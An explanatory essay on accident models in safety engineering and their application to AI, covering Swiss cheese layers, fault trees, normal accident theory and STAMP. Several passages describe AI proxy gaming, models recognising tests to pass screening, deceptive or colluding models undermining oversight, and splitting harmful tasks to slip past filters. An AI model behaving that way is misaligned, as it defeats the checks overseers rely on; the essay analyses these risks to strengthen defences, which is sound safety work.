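# Component-Failure and Systemic Accident Models in AI Safety

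## Event chains and whole systems: two ways to explain an accident

An accident model is a theory of how accidents happen and what leads to them. Engineers rely on one, often without noticing, whenever they investigate a crash, design a plant or estimate a risk, and it influences what they look for. An investigator who believes that operators cause most accidents will start with what the operators did. The models fall into two broad families. Component-failure models attribute an accident to the failure of a part, a barrier or an operator, usually within a chain of events. Systemic models attribute it to the structure and interactions of a whole system, including the people and organisations that build and run the machinery. Engineers call such a combination of people, organisations and technology a sociotechnical system, which can be as small as a driver and a car or as large as a national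 transport network.

A hazard is a condition or state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a leak of flammable gas. A component fails when it does not do what its requirements specify. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "failure", and Nancy Leveson (2011) uses it in *Engineering a Safer World* to distinguish reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events that cause unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. An operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable, but sometimes prevents a disaster by doing so because the procedure did not suit the circumstances.

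Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies this older debate to artificial intelligence in a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024). The fourth chapter, *Safety Engineering*, contrasts the two families of models. Hendrycks argues that hazardous technologies and the organisations that operate them form complex sociotechnical systems, and that event chains cannot adequately explain how accidents arise in these systems. Changing broad conditions, such as competitive pressure or an organisation's attitude to safety, can therefore be more effective than trying to block every event that might set off a disaster. Hendrycks still considers component-failure models good for identifying direct causes and suggesting targeted repairs, but argues that they miss much of what else contributes to accidents.

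### Falling dominoes

Chain-of-events reasoning treats an accident as a sequence of events, each causing the next, that can be traced back to a root cause. The classic example is the domino model, introduced in 1931 by Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and focused on workplace injuries. Its five dominoes are a worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault such as recklessness, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. Each domino knocks over the next, so removing any one of the first four prevents the injury. Leveson (2020) recounts in *Safety III* that Heinrich considered the third domino, the unsafe act or condition, the easiest and most effective to remove.

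Preventing an injury by removing one domino depends on the strong assumption that each event is necessary for the one after it. If the injury could have happened another way, it can still happen with the domino removed.

The component-failure tools in Hendrycks's sections on accident models are the Swiss cheese model, the bow tie model and fault tree analysis. Those sections do not discuss Heinrich, but Heinrich's dominoes are still worth knowing because they show the reasoning these tools share in its simplest form, and where it can go wrong.

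Leveson's main criticism of Heinrich's domino model is that it traces accidents back to the worker. The third domino includes unsafe conditions, but Heinrich treated them as the result of people's mistakes, and no domino represents design errors. Leveson remarks that if the wings fell off an aircraft, the model would somehow trace the crash to the pilot's actions and social ancestry. In the 1970s, other writers expanded the model and put management first in the sequence, but they kept a single chain of events and attributed most of them to human error.

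Leveson uses two DC-10 accidents to show that the choice of a root cause is arbitrary, and often convenient for whoever makes it. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The aircraft lost part of its cabin floor and the control cables that ran through it, but the pilot managed to land. Federal investigators and engineers at a subcontractor recommended changes to the design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked for a fix that would stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the cargo door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed, and 346 people died. A defender of event chains could answer that the manufacturer stopped too early, and that a longer chain would have reached a door that could look shut when it was not. Leveson replies that a design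 flaw is a standing feature rather than an event, so analysts who list events tend to leave it out.

### The Mars Polar Lander

Hendrycks's first of three arguments against event chains is that accidents can happen without any component failing. The example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that left Earth in January 1999 and crashed on Mars that December. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing so that the software could turn off the descent engines. When the folded legs extended, the sensors gave a signal that the software registered as a landing, so the engines stopped too soon and the craft fell. Hendrycks writes that each component worked as its designers intended, and that an interaction nobody had anticipated caused the loss.

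The official investigation supports most of this and complicates one part. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, convened a review board, and JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) sets out its findings. The board had no data from the descent, since the project had provided no telemetry for it, and so could not exclude other explanations. It had little doubt about the probable one, though, and reconstructed it in some detail:

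- The legs unfolded while the lander still hung from its parachute. Tests on similar hardware showed that this movement produced a brief false signal, and that at least one of the three legs would almost certainly have given a signal long enough for the software to accept. Two consecutive readings were sufficient.
- The software retained the false touchdown while the lander dropped its parachute and continued under engine power.
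- At an altitude of 40 metres the software began to act on touchdown signals, had one already, and cut the engines.
- The lander was then moving at about 13 metres per second. It hit the ground at about 22, against a planned 2.4.

Accounts differ on whether a component failed. Leveson says none did, because the legs and the software performed as their requirements specified, and the false signal was normal and expected. The board described the software, which was meant to ignore early signals, as "not properly implemented". The Los Angeles Times article *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* referred to a "software flaw".

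Most of this disagreement is about what counts as a failure. The software requirements did not specifically describe the false signals, so the software's designers made no allowance for them. The program met its written requirements but failed to do what the mission's engineers wanted, which was to ignore signals from legs still unfolding in mid-air. Someone else might count the requirement itself as the faulty part, since the person who wrote it left something out. The sensor can also be described either way, because JPL judged that it should have worked as expected electrically but noted that it had no filter against electrical noise.

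The first argument therefore holds under Leveson's definition of failure as a departure from the specification. Hendrycks's version is harder to defend because it depends on what the designers intended, and the board found that they had intended something else. Under either definition, sturdier legs or a more dependable computer would not have saved the lander, because perfectly reliable copies of the same parts would have repeated the same sequence.

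What happened before the landing also weakens the textbook's case. A team of more than fifty senior technical experts at JPL had prepared a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from a loss to its possible causes, and it included a premature signal from the touchdown sensor. The spacecraft's builder, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, described how the software had been designed and tested, which left the team with no concerns. Engineers had therefore found the danger with a component-failure method and then wrongly concluded that someone had dealt with it, so it would be a stretch to say that such methods cannot identify the causes of accidents like this one. The reasons the reassurance went unchallenged look more systemic. JPL had asked for a lander at about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier and already cheap mission, and had kept essentially no line management involved in the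 project.

### Loops and crowded rooms

The second argument is that causes can also run in loops. Hendrycks describes a machine-learning system that ranks advertisements and learns how relevant each one is from the clicks it receives. But clicks also depend on position, because people click more on whatever is at the top. The system's ranking therefore affects the data it learns from.

Suppose that two ads are equally relevant and that the top position doubles an ad's clicks. A ranker that ignores position will score the top ad as twice as relevant as the other and keep it there indefinitely. A ranker that overcorrects, dividing the top ad's clicks by three instead of two, will score it at two thirds of the other ad's relevance and swap them. It will then make the same error with the new top ad and swap them back. Hendrycks counts both results as failures, since the first keeps an ad on top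 undeservedly and the second makes the order random.

An investigator looking for the event that started this would not find one, because the cause is circular. The ad is on top because of its clicks, and it gets those clicks because it is on top. The investigator could write out every round of ranking as a separate link in a chain, but would have no reason to call one link the root cause rather than another. The adjustment for position needs correcting, and it was wrong in every round. The example is modest, though, since an engineer could fix the problem by changing one number in one component. It is therefore much stronger evidence against explaining accidents as linear chains of events than against examining components.

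The third argument is that background conditions can matter more than the event that triggers an accident. Hendrycks imagines an event planner whose guests keep spilling drinks at a crowded venue. The planner could ask the people who spilled drinks last time to be careful, but hiring a bigger room or inviting fewer people would work better, because someone in a crowd will get bumped. Safety engineers call the place where the bump happens the "sharp end" of the system and the higher-level conditions, here the density of the crowd, the "blunt end". Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. A single armed AI system need not lead to catastrophe, but the existence of such systems makes a disaster with a rogue one more likely, and minimizing their use might work better than adding safeguards against loss of control.

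Leveson gives the example of the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where the toxic chemical methyl isocyanate escaped in December 1984 and killed at least 2,000 people, by conservative estimates. A worker had been washing out pipes, and nobody had inserted the disk that should have backed up the valves in case they leaked. The company and the Indian government both blamed the worker. Leveson also points to errors in the plant's physical design, negligent management and deficient regulation, and argues that under these conditions some other event would have led to a loss if this one had not.

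That last claim is plausible but very hard to check, which is a weakness of the third argument. Hendrycks accepts that it might not be possible to prove that systemic factors directly caused an accident. After an accident, an analyst can nearly always find some pressure or poor attitude in the background, but showing that it made the accident more likely requires evidence from more than one accident.

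### Old and new assumptions

Hendrycks concludes that safety engineers largely regard chain-based methods as "overly simplistic and outdated", but cites no source for this, and it is doubtful as a description of the field. In 2020 Leveson, who has spent decades arguing against event chains, called them the "almost universal" model of causality in engineering. Engineers can keep using a method they think is outdated, but such wide use gives little reason to believe they think so. Leveson also accepts that event-based models explain physical phenomena well and work best for accidents in which one or several components fail. She objects to extending them to software, organisations and human decisions. It is fairer to attribute the judgement "outdated" to one school than to the whole field.

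The systemic school is largely Leveson's work. Hendrycks sums up the contrast in a table of old and new assumptions, much of which follows a table in Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, in places word for word. The new assumptions belong to STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her model of safety as a control problem. Four of the pairs are roughly as follows.

| Old assumption | New assumption |
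|---|---|
| More reliable components make a system safer. | High reliability is not enough for safety. |
| Chains of directly related events cause accidents. | Accidents are complex processes that involve the entire sociotechnical system. |
| Operators' errors cause most accidents. | Operators' errors are themselves a product of the environment. |
| Major accidents occur when random events coincide. | Systems tend to migrate toward states of higher risk. |

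The textbook's version differs from Leveson's. In the first pair, Leveson makes the stronger claim that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safety, since a system that fails into a harmless state can be safe even with poor components. In the last pair, Leveson adds that the migration is predictable and that good design can prevent it or early warning signs can reveal it, which makes the idea less fatalistic. The textbook's table also omits two of Leveson's pairs. In one, Leveson challenges the view that probabilistic risk analysis based on event chains is the best way to assess safety. In the other, a strange omission for a book about AI, Leveson argues that highly reliable software is not necessarily safe and that making it more reliable will do very little for safety.

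## Swiss cheese, bow ties and fault trees: counting barriers against harm

Any single safeguard can fail, so engineers use several layers of safeguards, an approach they call defence in depth. Preventative layers make an accident less likely, and protective layers limit the damage if one happens. Hendrycks illustrates the distinction with the Titanic. The watertight compartments in its hull were preventative, and its lifeboats were protective. The ship carried too few lifeboats, partly because their main purpose was to ferry passengers to another ship rather than to hold everyone at once.

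The Swiss cheese and bow tie models depict layers of barriers against harm. A fault tree shows the routes to harm that those barriers have to block.

### Slices and holes

In the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed from the late 1980s, each slice is a defence and each hole is a weakness in it. A hazard leads to harm only if holes in every slice line up. An organisation can make this less likely by adding slices or shrinking holes.

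Hendrycks applies the model to emergent capabilities, which are abilities that a larger AI model turns out to have although nobody expected them. The textbook proposes four slices:

- **Gradual scaling.** Developers train each model with, say, three times the computing power of the last one rather than ten times, so fewer new abilities appear at once.
- **Screening.** Testers look for hazardous abilities with broad sets of tests, by red teaming (attacking the model to find weaknesses) and by examining its internal representations.
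- **Staged release.** The developer gives the model to a few users first and deals with surprises before more people get it.
- **Monitoring.** After release, automatic tools look for unusual behaviour.

Suppose that a new model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computers. If the increase in computing power was small, the skill is probably modest. Testers may find it. If they miss it, a staged release may let a small group of users run into it before millions do, and monitoring may pick up what they are doing. Serious harm requires every slice to fail, but the slices depend on each other. The developer learns very little from a staged release if nobody is monitoring the first users, so a failure of monitoring also removes most of the value of the staged release.

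Layered defence is still current thinking in AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes a Swiss cheese diagram and says that the limits of individual safeguards mean defence in depth "may be needed" to prevent some harms. A developer might combine a safety-trained model with input and output filters and content monitors. Some layers lie outside the AI system, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack. The report makes no policy recommendations, so this is closer to a description of good practice than an instruction, though several AI companies refer to defence in depth in their safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues add that the approach mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks, which they take to include effects on the labour market and human autonomy.

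### The knot in the bow tie

A bow tie diagram has one adverse event at its centre, with preventative measures on the left and protective measures on the right. For a rock climber, the event is a fall, with chalk for a better grip on the left and a cushioned floor on the right.

Hendrycks draws a bow tie diagram for proxy gaming. Developers often cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI system, so they give it a measurable substitute, or proxy, and the system may score well on the proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. The central event is an AI gaming its proxy in a harmful way. The left side shows measures such as curbing any tendency to seek power and limiting the system's resources. The right side shows tools that detect behaviour resembling proxy gaming, so that operators can step in early.

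The bow tie diagram makes it easy to notice when one side has no barriers, but it can also make a system look safer than it is. As Hendrycks notes, limiting an AI's resources makes harmful gaming less likely and less severe, so an analyst could reasonably write it on both sides. It would then look like two barriers, but an AI that obtained more resources would defeat both at once.

A harder problem is that the centre of a bow tie has to be an event. Unlike a fall, proxy gaming may not happen at a particular moment, as with the ad-ranking system whose errors fed back into its own data. If a system has gamed its objective ever since training, gaming is its normal behaviour, and a tool that looks for departures from normal may not detect it. Operators would need to compare the system's results with what they wanted, which takes more work and is sometimes impossible.

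The bow tie is nevertheless widely used for major accident risks in industry. Bengio and colleagues list it among the methods for analysing AI risk, in the same table as STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard-finding method that grew out of Leveson's systemic model. Analysts can evidently use both families of methods.

### Working backward

A fault tree works back from a bad outcome to its causes. All the causes at an "and" branch have to be present, whereas any one of the causes at an "or" branch is enough.

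Hendrycks gives an example of each type of branch. A water pump can stop because of a mechanical or an electrical failure. One electrical cause is a blown fuse, which requires an overloaded circuit. A shorted wire or a power surge can cause the overload. A fire, by contrast, needs fuel, oxygen and enough heat. The type of branch determines how to prevent the outcome. Removing the fuel is enough to prevent the fire, but protecting the pump means dealing with every cause on the tree.

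If two independent causes each have a 1% chance of occurring, the chance that both occur is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%, which is about 200 times as high.

For AI, Hendrycks considers decision trees more flexible and often more applicable. They take the analyst through questions about the sources of risk, such as whether a unified group is accountable for creating the AI. If not, diffusion of responsibility is a risk, and if so, the analyst goes on to that group's beliefs, intentions and incentives. These questions are about organisations from the start, which is in tension with the textbook's criticism that component-failure methods neglect the wider system. A tree can include a company's incentives as easily as a fuse if someone thinks of them, but it cannot ensure that anyone follows up properly, as the Mars Polar Lander case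 showed.

### What is a layer worth?

The Swiss cheese model is equivalent to a fault tree with one large "and" branch, since harm requires every layer to fail. If the layers fail independently, the probability of harm is the product of their failure probabilities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* contains the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", but Hendrycks suggests in his textbook that, in many cases, it is reasonable to assume an extra layer removes about 90% of the remaining risk. Each such layer adds one "nine" of reliability, so two layers would take a system from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%.

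The textbook's example has three layers. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reject harmful requests, an "artificial conscience" makes it less likely to sacrifice human wellbeing to its objective, and AI watchdogs monitor it in use. Each misses 10% of cases. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

This only works if all three layers guard against the same danger, and here they do not entirely. Training a model to reject harmful requests does not stop it from harming people while carrying out a harmless request. Only the other two layers guard against that danger, so 1% gets through.

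Independence is the more serious assumption. Suppose that in 1% of cases a shared flaw defeats all three layers. Bengio and colleagues mention research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were scarce in their training data. If the watchdogs learned from similar data, a request in such a language might get past them as well. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so in the other 99% of cases it must miss about 9.1%, because 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091 ≈ 0.10. The chance that all three fail is then

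0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107,

or about 1.07%, nearly eleven times the original figure. Nobody could discover this by testing the layers separately, because each would still stop 90% of cases.

The shared flaw also changes which new layer is worth buying:

| Protection | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers, each missing 10% | 0.1% |
| Three layers, each missing 10%, with a shared flaw in 1% of cases | 1.07% |
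| The same three, plus a fourth that misses 10% and has the same flaw | 1.01% |
| The same three, plus an independent fourth that misses 30% | 0.32% |

A mediocre layer that fails for its own reasons does far more good here than a better one that fails along with the rest.

Measurements suggest that AI safeguards often fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that pairs of AI judges missed the same dangerous actions much more often than independence predicts, while a judge paired with a fixed set of rules did so at close to the predicted rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of programs that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models tended to fail the same tests, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures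 had been independent. Buying models from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent layers. *Towards Safe World Models*, a 2026 survey, recommends that safeguards draw on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or component cannot defeat them all.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a work on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, warns that a barrier can appear available while it contains a hidden fault. The barrier's value depends partly on whether engineers find the fault before they next need the barrier. Extra layers can also interfere with one another, a danger the sociologist Charles Perrow emphasised when he warned that redundancy adds complexity.

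All of these calculations treat failures as random, which is a poor description of an attacker. Even if each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of getting through three independent layers, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Attackers also learn from what fails. Bengio and colleagues describe an initiative that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. One known technique is to split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations, which can defeat several filters at once. A capable AI system could look for holes too. Models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to behave differently, so a misaligned model might pass the screening because it recognised the test.

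### Seven techniques and their common weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to alignment techniques, the methods that developers use or propose to stop AI systems from causing harm. They point out that ten independent techniques, each with a 10% chance of failure, would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. If the failures were perfectly correlated, the ten would be no better than one. To see where real techniques fall between these extremes, they compare seven of them against seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

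- **Cost:** developers may be unwilling or unable to pay for safety, often in the form of worse performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in development to pretend that they share human goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to undermine the oversight of one another.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
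- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** what a model learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Weaknesses in Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours the kind they prefer | All except cost and collusion |
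| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the outputs according to written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge | All except deception; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Engineers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
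| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | Cost, generalisation |

The three cheapest techniques to add to today's models, the two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these alone is very risky. They are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, because the two share only one weakness in their table, generalisation. But a second technique cannot offset cost as it might other weaknesses, so if debate proves too expensive, pairing it with something cheap will not make developers adopt it. Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system that uses debate, so nobody can yet say whether the combination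 works.

The analysis is theoretical, and the paper calls it exploratory. Some of the table's entries are doubtful. For instance, the table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. The paper also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, so it says little about the watchdogs and screening in Hendrycks's examples. Most importantly, a mark in the table means that a technique could fail under some condition, but doesn't indicate how often. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception and still fail on different occasions. The table is a good guide to where techniques might share flaws, but the 1% in the calculation above cannot be derived from it.

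### Is Swiss cheese a chain of events?

Hendrycks groups the Swiss cheese model with chain-of-events reasoning. Safety scientists have argued about this classification for two decades, and much of the argument concerns a part of Reason's model that the textbook leaves out.

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the history of the Swiss cheese model. James Reason became interested in human error after absent-mindedly spooning cat food into a teapot, and later studied how such errors combine with the failings of organisations. In 1987 the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a set of overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. Some holes were active failures, such as an operator's mistake. Others were latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers create through decisions about training, maintenance and the like, and which can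 lie dormant for years. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because an organisation can find them before an accident. In 2000 he published a simplified version for doctors, which is the source of the familiar cheese picture. That diagram doesn't distinguish active from latent errors, although the article does.

Critics still regard the Swiss cheese model as a chain. Erik Hollnagel calls it "complex linear" because it combines latent conditions and risky acts but still places them along a line. Leveson writes that Reason "reinvented the domino model" with slices of cheese in place of dominoes. She objects that the model assumes the barriers are independent and leaves out the underlying causes of events. Her *Safety III* classifies both models as linear chains of failure events.

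Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, rejects this criticism almost entirely. A falling domino knocks over the next one, but when one barrier fails, the next normally holds. Each barrier's failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. Hopkins adds that major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were not, rather than because of some wildly improbable coincidence, and that asking why they were missing leads to the organisation. This is a good answer to the charge that Reason ignored underlying causes. The contrast with dominoes is weaker, since Heinrich admitted that his sequence could stop at any point and also wanted to prevent accidents by removing one necessary step. Hopkins also concedes that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, as with dominoes.

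Larouzee and Le Coze also defend the model as systemic because it covers senior decision-makers as well as front-line workers. They suggest that some of the criticism is commercially motivated, because safety models help to sell consulting. This applies to both sides, since Reason and Wreathall also had a consulting company. Hopkins was writing for a volume in Reason's honour.

Underwood and Waterson (2014), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, tested the rival models more directly by applying them to the same accident, a train derailment at Grayrigg in England. They compared a model derived from Reason's with STAMP and another systemic method, and concluded that the Swiss cheese model still offers a systems thinking approach, although STAMP might suit researchers better. This is evidence against dismissing Reason's model as outdated, though one derailment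 can't settle the question.

Reason's full model is probably best described as partly systemic, but the popular drawing is not. Even the full model barely covers feedback, or how a decision in one part of an organisation changes the holes elsewhere. The drawing leaves out the organisation's role in making the holes, and practitioners do not always supply what is missing. Larouzee and Le Coze cite a 2005 survey of health professionals who used the model, in which only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes.

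Latent conditions also affect the arithmetic, because a single management decision can weaken many layers at once. The caption to Hendrycks's diagram lists safety culture as one layer of defence alongside red teaming, but a poor safety culture also widens the holes in all the other layers. For example, a company in a hurry to release a model may shorten the red teaming, rush the staged release and leave too few people to read the monitoring alerts.

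## Normal accidents, control and drift: how systemic models work

Systemic models start from the connections between barriers, and between those barriers and the organisation behind them. The oldest systemic theory in Hendrycks's textbook is also the most pessimistic.

### Too complex to understand, too fast to stop

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) classifies systems by two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can isolate it. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly predictable ways. Perrow points out that a university is complex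 but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision.

Operators can manage either property alone. They have time to work out what is going wrong in a loosely coupled system, and they can prepare for the failures of a simple one. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, they lack the time they need to understand what is going wrong. Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they happen often.

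At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) includes this accident among those in which the instruments showed only that power had reached a valve, not whether the valve had moved. The operators therefore misunderstood the reactor's state. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) says they made matters worse by following their training.

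Such systems also make contradictory demands on the people who run them. A *Book Review* of Perrow's work explains that complexity requires operators who can act promptly on their own judgement, while tight coupling requires central control because each operator's actions affect everyone else's work. An organisation that is good at letting operators use their own judgement tends to be bad at central control, and vice versa.

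Perrow warns that extra safeguards can themselves cause accidents. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow notes that tests of a new safety system also helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could cover for the other's errors. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, not from the control software itself. Hendrycks adds that operators with several monitoring systems may receive contradictory instructions and not know which to believe. A company that adds a third AI monitor to two existing ones could have the same problem.

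Perrow concluded that nobody should build complex, tightly coupled systems if their accidents would be extremely serious. Hendrycks's summary of the theory omits this conclusion and recommends managing the risks and reducing complexity where possible. This softens Perrow's position considerably, since anyone who thinks advanced AI is complex, tightly coupled and potentially catastrophic would have to take his advice as a reason not to build it.

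### The reply from the aircraft carriers

Other researchers replied that some organisations run hazardous technology for years with very few accidents. They studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and called them high reliability organisations. Hendrycks lists five habits that these researchers considered important:

- They report and study small failures and near misses.
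- They distrust simple explanations and employ people with different backgrounds who will suggest several.
- They watch operations closely enough to notice early when something is odd.
- They practise improvising, so that an unfamiliar problem is less of a shock.
- They let anyone raise an alarm and leave decisions to whoever knows most about the matter, regardless of rank.

Dulac and colleagues reject most of this as a guide for complex systems. They promote STAMP as the alternative, so they are hardly neutral, but their main objection is strong: the organisations in these studies lack the properties that worried Perrow. Air traffic controllers deliberately keep coupling loose by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting the interactions between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. La Porte and Consolini, two of the researchers who studied these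 organisations, also credited them with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which rules out interactive complexity. If anything, the good record of such organisations supports Perrow.

Some of these organisations can also put safety first unusually easily. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when the crew could cancel flights in bad weather without losing much. A company with a product to sell has less freedom. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing, but this authority covers only aborting, a simple decision that is unlikely to cause trouble elsewhere. Local decisions are riskier when they interact. Before the Zeebrugge ferry accident, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable did not know how their decisions affected one another.

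The definition of a high reliability organisation is weak too. The researcher Roberts proposed that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that many hazardous activities could fail at any second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so an organisation could have a fatal accident every day and still qualify.

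Leveson went further in a 2026 paper on healthcare, writing that organisations that followed these principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past thirty years. She cites the explosion at the Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. She does not compare them with organisations that ignored the principles, so the two cases show at most that following the principles does not guarantee safety.

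Hendrycks's textbook accepts several of these objections, including that operators of new technologies rarely have near-complete knowledge of them, but it still recommends AI systems that "function like HROs" (high-reliability organizations). The habits of these organizations are probably worth copying, and even Dulac and colleagues admire the safety culture on aircraft carriers. But carriers have changed slowly over about 75 years, while AI models change substantially within months, so the carriers' record is poor evidence that the same habits would be enough for AI.

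The several near misses at some of these organisations do not settle the dispute, because a pessimist can attribute the escapes to luck and an optimist can attribute them to precautions. Suppose an organisation has had twenty near misses and no accident. If each had a 5% chance of becoming an accident, the chance of escaping all twenty was 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it was about 98%. The clean record therefore favours the optimist by less than three to one, which is weak evidence. To learn more, investigators would have to find out how close each near miss came to disaster and what stopped it.

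### Safety as a control problem

Leveson agrees with Perrow about what makes systems dangerous but thinks engineers can do more about it. Investigators using STAMP ask why the existing controls did not prevent an accident. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation, and it needs a goal, a way to act on the process it controls, feedback about the state of that process, and a model of how the process behaves. The model may contain only one or two variables, as a thermostat's does, or be far more complicated, like an air traffic controller's. The controller uses the model to choose its actions and uses feedback to keep the model up to date. Its actions have to enforce safety constraints, which are limits on the system's behaviour that prevent hazards.

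Leveson gives the example of a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred. One day, just after the catalyst had gone in and while the cooling water was still flowing slowly, a signal indicated that a gearbox was low on oil. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

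As with the Mars Polar Lander, the software met its written requirements. But the designers had left out a safety constraint that water must be flowing whenever catalyst starts to enter the reactor. The software could have enforced this constraint by always opening the water valve first.

The same loop recurs at every level of a sociotechnical system. Legislators pass laws, regulators turn them into standards, managers set policies and budgets, and operators run the process. The people at each level impose constraints on the level below and need feedback to know whether those constraints are working. Dulac and colleagues give the example of Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had eliminated a public water-testing laboratory, and the private companies that took over had no duty to report bacterial contamination to the ministries.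 As a result, officials still had the authority to act but no longer received the information they needed to know when to use it.

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic because the only engineering solution he considers is redundancy. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, loosen the coupling between parts, or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires. These measures often reduce complexity. Engineers also don't need to foresee every accident, since a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has predicted every way it might sink.

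This is a good answer to the claim that safety measures in such systems only make matters worse, but it does less to show that accidents are avoidable. Dulac and colleagues concede that designers choose complex, tightly coupled systems because these often do more and work more efficiently, and they say only that simpler designs can "usually" achieve the same basic goals. How much performance to give up is a political and moral question as well as a technical one. A large AI model also seems hard to simplify, because much of its behaviour comes from training rather than from a design engineers wrote. Loosening the coupling around it, for instance by requiring a delay before it can take certain actions, looks more practical.

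### How to analyse an order to halt

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA, the STAMP-based method for finding hazards, into four steps. Suppose a company runs an AI agent for its customers and can order it to halt.

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the constraints that would prevent the hazards. One loss here is harm to outsiders. The hazard is that the agent attacks other people's computers, and the constraint reverses it: the agent must not attack them, and if it does, the company must detect the attack and stop it.
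2. **Draw the control structure.** An operations team can send the halt order to the servers that run the agent, and monitoring software reports back to the team. Above the team are managers who decide when it may use the order.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analysts ask when the order, or its absence, could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways.
4. **Explain how they could happen.** The analysts look for reasons why someone might give an unsafe order, or why a safe one might not work.

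| How a control action can be unsafe | Example with the order to halt |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is necessary | The agent is breaking into another company's computers and the team does nothing. |
| Someone gives it when it is harmful | The team halts the agent while it is moving a hospital's patient records, and doctors lose access to them. |
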